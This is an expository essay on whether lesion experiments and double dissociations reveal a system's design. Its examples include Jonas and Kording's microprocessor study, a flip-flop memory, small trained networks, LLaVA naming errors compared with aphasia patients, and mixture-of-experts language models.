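A circuit is an imperfect standard for judging what we infer from failures, because one behaviour can have several circuits. Systems that people designed are a better standard, since the designers know what each part does. Researchers have damaged a few of these systems to see whether they could infer the design from the failures.

### A microprocessor and three video games

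In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tried neuroscientists' methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers had already photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors, so a computer could simulate each one. Jonas and Kording treated starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the processor's "behaviours". They lesioned one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and counted a game as lost if the processor never drew its first frame. Lesions to 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, lesions to 200 stopped two, lesions to 186 stopped one, and the rest had no effect.

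If one lesion stops only Donkey Kong and another stops only Space Invaders, the result is a double dissociation, but it doesn't show that either transistor is specialized for a game. Each transistor belongs to some simple circuit, such as an adder for binary digits, and the processor runs every game by carrying out a long list of simple instructions. Suppose Donkey Kong's start-up code uses an operation that the other two games don't use until later. Damage to the transistors for that operation would then stop only Donkey Kong of the three, but it would also stop a fourth game that used the operation at start-up. The lesion shows that the transistor is necessary for starting Donkey Kong and not for starting the other two, but it doesn't show what the transistor does.

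Of the 1,946 transistors that mattered, 80% were needed for every game and 186, fewer than 10%, for just one. We would expect this if the games share one general-purpose machine. Reporting only those 186 would be more misleading than reporting the full count, because it would hide how many transistors all the games depend on.

Jonas and Kording think that better tasks would have helped. If they had controlled the exact code, they could have made the processor repeat one mathematical operation at every step. If disabling a transistor stopped every program that adds and no others, that transistor would probably belong to an adder. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped, because the researchers could have looked for them. Counting letters is probably more like running a game than performing a single operation, since a model has to understand the question, find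 the letters, keep a tally and produce a digit. Jonas and Kording's idea of understanding also includes knowing how each part turns its inputs into outputs, so even a perfect map of where each operation happens would not be enough.

### A memory that holds one letter

Chater and Ganis, in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, used a device small enough that we can follow what each lesion does. It receives a stream of a's and b's and has two tasks. In repetition, it outputs each letter as it arrives. In rehearsal, it holds one letter, keeps outputting it, and ignores all later letters. Chater and Ganis cut wires and damaged components one at a time. Five lesions impaired only repetition, nine impaired only rehearsal, and 16 impaired both.

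The device is a flip-flop, the circuit that stores a single bit in a computer. Its first half either lets the current letter through or blocks it, and its second half is a loop that keeps the last letter that got through. Repetition and rehearsal both use both halves, but the first half stays open during repetition, while in rehearsal it opens for one letter and then closes. The obvious diagram, with a box for each task and a third box that chooses between them, therefore doesn't match the device.

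The double dissociation arises because the tasks require the same parts to do different things. Some lesions left the memory able to change from a to b but not back. This ruined repetition, because the output stayed at b after the first b, but spared rehearsal, which requires storing only one letter. Other lesions left the device unable to hold a letter after the first half had closed. This ruined rehearsal but not repetition, where the input is always present. The two tasks therefore do have separable mechanisms, but it is a mistake to assign each task its own module. Plaut's reading network makes the same mistake easy to make.

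A few strange errors were more informative than the scores. One lesion made the device output the opposite letter during repetition, turning "aabab" into "bbaba", and alternate endlessly between a and b during rehearsal. The three-box diagram can't explain these errors. The lesion had damaged an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A storage loop with two inverters settles on one value, but with only one it keeps flipping. Recording only that both tasks were impaired would have missed the best clue to the design.

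Chater and Ganis also use the circuit to criticise the idea that damage removes some amount of a resource. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Damage that fixes its output at 0 leaves it correct for three of the four possible pairs of inputs, and so does damage that makes it copy its first input. The two lesions are equally severe when measured by the number of correct outputs, but they can affect the device very differently. A crossover rules out a single resource, which excludes few possibilities for a device like this one.

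### Networks that learned their own structure

Nobody designs the parts of a trained network, so Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, first worked out what each hidden unit in several small networks responded to. They then removed the units one at a time and checked whether the resulting errors led to the same description of each unit.

For one task, the errors caused by removing a hidden unit generally matched the unit's role. The networks had to copy eight binary digits, but flip the last three if the first four were all 0 or all 1. In the network that Medler and colleagues describe in detail, ten of the 16 hidden units each represented one input digit, three represented the exceptions, and three had no clear role. Removing a unit from the first group mostly caused errors on ordinary patterns, removing one from the second mostly caused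 errors on exceptions, and removing one from the third did almost nothing.

The other task was to classify logical arguments built on "if … then", "or" or "not both". Medler and colleagues trained two networks with different kinds of unit and picked out a pair of contrasting lesions in each.

| Unit removed | Arguments the network then got wrong | Arguments the unit responded to |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1, unit 5 | if–then | if–then, not both |
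| Network 1, unit 6 | not both | not both |
| Network 2, unit 2 | if–then, or | if–then, or |
| Network 2, unit 8 | if–then, not both | if–then, not both |

Unit 5 in the first network responded to "not both" arguments as well as "if … then" arguments, but the lesions formed a perfect double dissociation, which suggested that it dealt only with "if … then". Medler and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone would have given the wrong structure. This seems a little harsh, because the network classified every "not both" argument correctly without unit 5. The unit's response to those arguments may have been redundant, or the network may never have used it, as can happen with information that a probe reads. The lesion correctly showed what the network could not do without unit 5, though it did not fully describe the unit.

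### Scoring lesions against a hidden design

These examples show that mistakes are possible, but not how common they are. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) comes closer to measuring a success rate. Tomaszewski built artificial systems with 24 parts each and hid the parts' roles from the program that had to discover them. Three parts were critical. Three pairs were redundant, meaning either part was enough, and three were complementary, meaning both parts were needed. The remaining parts were replaceable, spare, weak or idle.

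Let $C$ be how much a lesion changes the system's output. The interaction between parts $i$ and $j$ is

$$J(i,j)=C(\{i,j\})-C(\{i\})-C(\{j\}).$$

Suppose a pair contributes 0.2 to the output. If the pair is redundant, removing one part doesn't change the output and removing both lowers it by 0.2, so $J=0.2$. If the pair is complementary, removing either part or both lowers the output by 0.2, so $J=-0.2$.

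Across 20 systems, single lesions identified the critical parts perfectly, but so did the size of the weights, without any lesions. Single lesions can't identify redundant or complementary pairs, because adding up their effects amounts to predicting $J=0$ for every pair. The program therefore also lesioned 56 of the 276 possible pairs, tried eight substitutions of one part for another, and used the results to predict the remaining pairs. Tomaszewski scored its ranking of pairs by average precision, which is 1 if all the true pairs come first and about 0.01 if the order is random. The program scored 0.54 for redundant pairs and only 0.02 for complementary ones.

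The low score was due to the program's predictions, not to a limit of lesioning itself. Tomaszewski had checked that every system contained the intended interactions, so lesioning all 276 pairs should have revealed both kinds. Testing every pair is feasible with 24 parts, but a model with 1,000 attention heads has almost 500,000 pairs. The test also measured only the total change in one output, not whether one ability failed while another survived.

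### Reasoning from a part that is missing

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) used the method in reverse. They started with a part they took to be missing from a model and used the model's errors to draw a conclusion about people.

According to one long-standing theory, people name a picture in two stages. They first select a word by its meaning and then assemble its sounds. LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that can describe pictures, produces text tokens and has no stage for sounds. Yang and colleagues reasoned that if people do have a separate sound stage, a damaged LLaVA should make errors of meaning on the same pictures as patients with aphasia, but make sound-related errors on different pictures than the patients do.

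They damaged one layer at a time by multiplying some of its weights by random factors. Even the mildest noise reversed the sign of about 18% of the affected weights. Over roughly 37 million naming attempts, they recorded how often each of 175 pictures led to each kind of response, and compared these rates with those of 88 patients.

| Response | Prediction | Correlation across pictures (95% interval) |
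|---|---|---|
| Correct | match | 0.50 (0.37 to 0.61) |
| Related meaning ("dog" for "cat") | match | 0.32 (0.17 to 0.46) |
| Related meaning and sound | match | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.52) |
| Unrelated word | match | 0.44 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Nonword that sounds like the target | left open | 0.35 (0.21 to 0.47) |
| No response | left open | 0.42 (0.29 to 0.54) |
| Formal error ("mat" for "cat") | no match | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.26) |
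| Neologism (nonword unlike the target) | no match | 0.08 (−0.06 to 0.23) |

All six definite predictions came true. But in the two-stage theory, nonwords come from the sound stage, as formal errors and neologisms do, so the most natural prediction was that nonwords wouldn't match either, but they did. Yang and colleagues explain this after the fact by saying that a word's meaning determines how vulnerable it is to nonword errors, and they suggest that the sound stage has two parts. The prediction about formal errors wasn't blind, since the same group had already found that damaged LLaVA makes too few of them.

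The six matches may occur only because some pictures are hard for everyone. Patients named the stethoscope correctly 16% of the time, and the damaged model 24%. A hard picture gives more opportunities for every kind of error, so the error rates could correlate even if people and the model fail for unrelated reasons. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about nonwords. The most common error on a picture was also never the same for patients and the model, except when both mostly gave no response. A better test would take only the failed attempts on each picture and compare patients and the model on the share of each error type, such as errors of meaning and formal errors.

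The two missing correlations are just as hard to interpret. The intervals for formal errors and errors of meaning overlap, and a rough test that treats the correlations of 0.11 and 0.32 as independent gives a $p$-value of about 0.04 for their difference. When the damage was to layer 19, the correlation for formal errors rose to 0.27. With 175 pictures, that has a $p$-value of about 0.0003, which remains significant after correction for testing 40 layers. Yang and colleagues show that the model's error rates hardly change from one random seed to another, but we can't infer from this how reliable the patients' rates are for each kind of error.

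The argument also depends on LLaVA having no information about how words sound, which is not certain. LLaVA has no stage for sounds, but ordinary language models have no stage for spelling and still learn a good deal about the letters in their tokens. A model could similarly learn from rhymes and dictionaries which words sound alike. LLaVA differs from a patient in many other ways too. For example, it failed almost completely on pictures of an iron and a rake because it didn't recognise them. Yang and colleagues rightly suggest adding a component trained on speech as a follow-up, to see whether formal errors begin to match.

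They did not correct for testing eight categories, but this matters little because the largest $p$-value among the six matches was 0.000016, which stays far below 0.05 when multiplied by eight. A much bigger problem is that the result depends on the software. When Yang and colleagues ran the same model in a second program for damaging and testing models, only one or two of the eight categories matched. Until someone explains this difference, the pattern is weak evidence about how people name pictures.

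### Language models with built-in parts

The most relevant test for language models would use one with a known design. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) built such a model by making four copies of every layer of a small Llama model. They trained each copy, called an expert, on sentences about language, logic, social situations or general knowledge. They then trained a small network, called a router, to send each token to one expert per layer, and finally trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples.

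In the clearest case, the effects of lesions matched the model's design. In the 2026 version of *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, removing the logic expert caused large drops on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly improved the scores. On two broader benchmarks, some groups of questions depended on one expert and others on several. The method for finding language units by comparing sentences with non-words also worked, since most of the units it selected were in the language expert. In the earlier version of the paper, a similar search for units that deal with other people's beliefs didn't find the social expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to a small set of test items.

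However, the researchers already knew which expert to remove and which test scores should drop. Inferring the experts from the scores would be harder, especially for questions that depend on several experts. The experts' labels may also be inaccurate, because the final round of training could have changed what each expert does.

Separate parts don't necessarily have separate jobs. Many large models divide their MLPs into experts without assigning them subjects. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested one of these, Command A+, which has 128 experts and uses eight at a time. It reports that the model's apparent modularity "mostly dissolves" under a causal test.

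A stricter test is possible with models built to have a known structure. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and InterpBench is a collection of transformers trained to contain known circuits. Researchers use them to check methods that look inside a model. We know of no study that gave an analyst only a transformer's failures and then scored the analyst's diagram against the true design, so nobody can yet say how often this kind of inference is right for language models.

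The experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher could compile many small transformers that count both letters and words, half with one shared counter and half with two separate ones. The researcher would damage them all in the same way, show an analyst only the resulting scores, and record how often the analyst identified the right design. The same data would give the likelihood ratio that Plunkett and Bandelow could not get from lesioning a single-route network alone. Compiled transformers are much tidier than trained ones, so high accuracy by the analyst would be encouraging but not conclusive. Low accuracy would be more decisive, because the inference is unlikely to work better on a messier model.
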